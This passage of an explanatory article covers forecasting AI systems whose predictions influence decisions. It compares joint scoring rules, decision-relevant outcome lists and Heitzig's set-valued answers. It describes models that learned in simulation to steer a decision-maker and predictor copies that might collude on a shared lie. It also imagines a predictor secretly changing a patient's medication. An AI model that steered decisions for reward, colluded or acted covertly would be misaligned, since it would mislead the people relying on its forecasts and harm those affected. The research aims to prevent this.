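The main theorem assumes two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can increase its reward by changing only its own answers, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth, and every predictor's forecast for that action is honest. Averaging two predictors' forecasts also works if the decision-maker maximizes expected utility. A further theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes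 alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee honest forecasts and the right action, so developers shouldn't expect an ordinary reward for accuracy to have the same effect.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. In the hospital example, a predictor could report almost any risk between 20% and 100% for going without extra care and lose nothing. The hospital would make the right choice without learning how bad the alternative was. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to train another AI system on the predicted results of actions it didn't take. If the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions, the predictors have a reason to be honest about all of those, but still not about actions the decision-maker would never take.

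### Which actions and outcomes to ask about

Joint scoring works best with a detailed list of actions. If the list includes a broad action such as "extra care", which might cover many treatments, the forecast for that action could still influence which treatment the doctors use. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 actions take about ten comparisons.

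The list of outcomes matters too, because an honest forecast can mislead if it lumps different outcomes together. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a manager deciding whether to replace some old software.

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
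| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new software 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure, and the manager assumes they are equally likely, the manager's estimates become 7.10 and 7.83. The manager then switches to the new software, although every number in the forecast is correct.

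Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for a single predictor can reliably produce the simplest list of categories that contains everything relevant, but that two predictors can produce it. One proposes a list, and the other may split its categories further. If the split changes the manager's decision, the second predictor earns a bonus and the first is penalized. The first predictor therefore does best by proposing the shortest list for which no further split would change the decision.

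In one test, a model learned to reveal as few pixels as possible of a handwritten digit while a second model identified it. After training, the first model revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the second was right more than 98.5% of the time. In another test, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model pick the better of two programs without seeing the code. Describing the competition in the prompt led to fewer tests and better choices than ordinary requests for short, relevant lists, even though there was no second predictor. These are good results for choosing what to report, but they don't measure whether a predictor would steer a decision toward an easier outcome.

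### What happened in training

*Joint Scoring Rules* tests for steering directly in a small simulation. A model receives eight numbers that describe the situation and forecasts the results of eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A separate network with random parameters determines the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences tends to pick the action whose forecast it prefers. The training updates include the forecast's effect on that choice, so they contain the term for changing the data and give the model an incentive to steer.

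The untreated models learned to influence the choice. They ended up with the highest accuracy on the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Steering reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision-maker from taking it. The model also had less incentive to correct the forecast if the correction would make the action more attractive.

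Two versions of joint scoring prevented this. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts. In the other, the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model and trained each against the other. Under both versions, the model became more accurate on the chosen actions and across all eight, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

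A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer and compared three treatments. Deleting the term for changing the data reduced the steering. Making the model compete against an identical copy worked about equally well, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. The dropout version unlearned steering faster and more completely, and the decision-maker did better with it. Its advantage was statistically significant over deleting the term, but not over the identical copy.

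A developer who can delete that term gains little from adding an identical competitor. Joint scoring would be more valuable in reinforcement learning on live outcomes, where the score includes the effect and there is no separate term to delete, but the simulation didn't test this.

The two versions of *Joint Scoring Rules* explain the success of dropout differently. The earlier draft suggests that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The published version suggests that a predictor gains when the decision-maker picks an action that it forecasts more accurately than the other predictor does. That incentive helped here, but it also gives the predictor a reason to favor one action over another.

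### Unequal knowledge and collusion

That incentive becomes dangerous when one predictor knows much more than its rival. Suppose B knows nothing and answers 50% to every question, and the hospital averages the forecasts. B's score is always −0.693, so A's reward is its own score plus a constant, which gives A the same reason to steer as an ordinary score would. If A is honest, the average forecast risk of death is 35% with extra care and 70% without it, so the hospital gives the care and A receives 0.193. If A instead says that 95% of patients die with extra care, the average forecast with care rises to 72.5%, so the hospital withholds the care and A receives 0.368.

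More generally, a predictor gains from outcomes that its rival predicts poorly. A predictor that could also act might create such an outcome, for example by secretly changing a patient's medication and being the only one to forecast the result. Joint scoring cancels a benefit only if both predictors share it, so it wouldn't stop a predictor from closing the market if it could hide the closure from its rival.

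Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but they might collude. Hudson and colleagues made the rewards add up to zero so that a shared lie can't benefit both. This removes the gain from collusion but doesn't make honesty rewarding. Copies that expect to give identical answers expect a reward of zero whatever they predict, even if both report to the hospital that 95% die with extra care. The theorem assumes that each predictor treats the other's answer as fixed. If copies reason about their answers jointly, even a faint preference left over from other training could determine what they predict.

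A similar tie arises when a predictor makes a public forecast with no list of actions to choose from. Suppose the newspaper prints one predictor's forecast of a bank run, and a second predictor reads it and submits a hidden forecast. If the paper prints 97%, the actual chance is 94%, so the second predictor answers 94% and wins. If the paper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance equals the printed figure, so the second predictor can only match it. The first predictor therefore has a reason to give a self-consistent answer but no reason to prefer one over another, so something else has to determine which one the newspaper prints.

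### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the oracle not pick a single answer. In the example of the founder's startup, 10%, 80% and 90% would each become correct if the oracle announced it. An oracle that favored the company's success could therefore announce 90% and be right.

Under Heitzig's proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities that stays correct however a reader narrows it. If f(C′) is the chance of success when people act on C′, the set C must satisfy

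C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }

The oracle reports the smallest set that contains every probability that could result when readers act on some part of the set, and no others. Such a set always exists because adding values to a set can add possible reactions but never remove any, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution under that condition.

Readers can also ignore the answer, which counts as acting on an empty set. The chance of success is then 40%, so 40% has to be in the set. That leads to further values:

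| What people act on | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 23% |
| "31% or 40%" | 27% |

In this example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and moves the chance back toward 40%, so "31% or 40%" leads to a higher chance than 31% alone. Each result joins the set and creates new combinations for readers to act on. New results gradually extend the set down toward 10%. The final answer contains every value from 10% to about 26%, and scattered values such as 27%, 31% and 40%.

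The set never reaches 80% or 90%. Announcing any single figure between 10% and 80% lowers the chance below that figure, so a process that starts at 40% moves down. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent answer, which here gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. A simpler option is to require a single unbroken range. Suppose people never react more extremely to a range than to the individual values in it, and a higher announced figure never lowers the chance. Then the smallest range lies between the chance without a forecast and the self-consistent answer that repeated announcements would reach. For the startup, that would be 10% to 40%.

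Under any of these rules, the oracle has nothing to choose. The rules treat success and failure alike. If the forecast can't affect the event, the smallest set shrinks to one ordinary probability. But somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice affects the company's chance of success. By Heitzig's formula, the chance is about 22% if the oracle publishes the smallest set and 41% if it publishes 10% to 90%. The smallest set also depends on where the process starts. If the chance without a forecast had been 85%, announcements would have drifted up toward 90% instead.

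The answers can also be too wide to use. A founder deciding whether to quit her job learns little from "10% to 90%", even if the width correctly reflects how much the result depends on people's reactions.

Sets are also hard to score. When the company fails, nobody can easily say whether "10% to 26%" was a better answer than "10% to 40%", and ordinary proper scoring rules don't apply. Heitzig's workaround is to train a network to give a single probability of success for each set the oracle might publish. A separate search program then uses those estimates to build the answer. Developers can score the network in the usual way, as long as they don't also train it on which set the search selects.

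But we only observe the result of publishing one set, so most of the network's estimates go untested, like the hospital's forecasts for treatments it doesn't give. Heitzig lists this as an open question. A network with a preference about the company could in principle change which set is published by misstating how people would react to unpublished answers, even if the search program follows its rule exactly. The search can also be slow, because a set of 20 values has over a million subsets. Restricting answers to ranges between whole percentages reduces the possibilities to about 5,000.

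### The same bank under each design

The designs remove different things, as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run illustrates. Without a forecast, the chance of a run is 30%. The last row uses ranges and assumes that readers don't overreact to them.

| Design | What it removes | What the newspaper prints | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential score | Most of the inaccuracy | 94% or 8%, depending on the direction of the curve | A yes-or-no question and a known limit on influence |
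| Joint scoring | The benefit of an easier outcome | 10%, 60% or 90%, with no preference | Equally informed predictors |
| Set-valued answer | The oracle's discretion | 10% to 30% | Estimates of reactions to unpublished answers |

The exponential score is the weakest protection against steering, since it can make a harmful forecast more accurate without reducing the oracle's incentive to give it. Joint scoring addresses that incentive and is most useful to a user like the hospital, which can list its options and commit to a way of choosing among them. A bank's customers each make their own decision, so the newspaper can't ask for a forecast under every possible combination of responses. The newspaper could use joint scoring to get a self-consistent forecast, but would still need a rule for breaking the tie between 10% and 90%.
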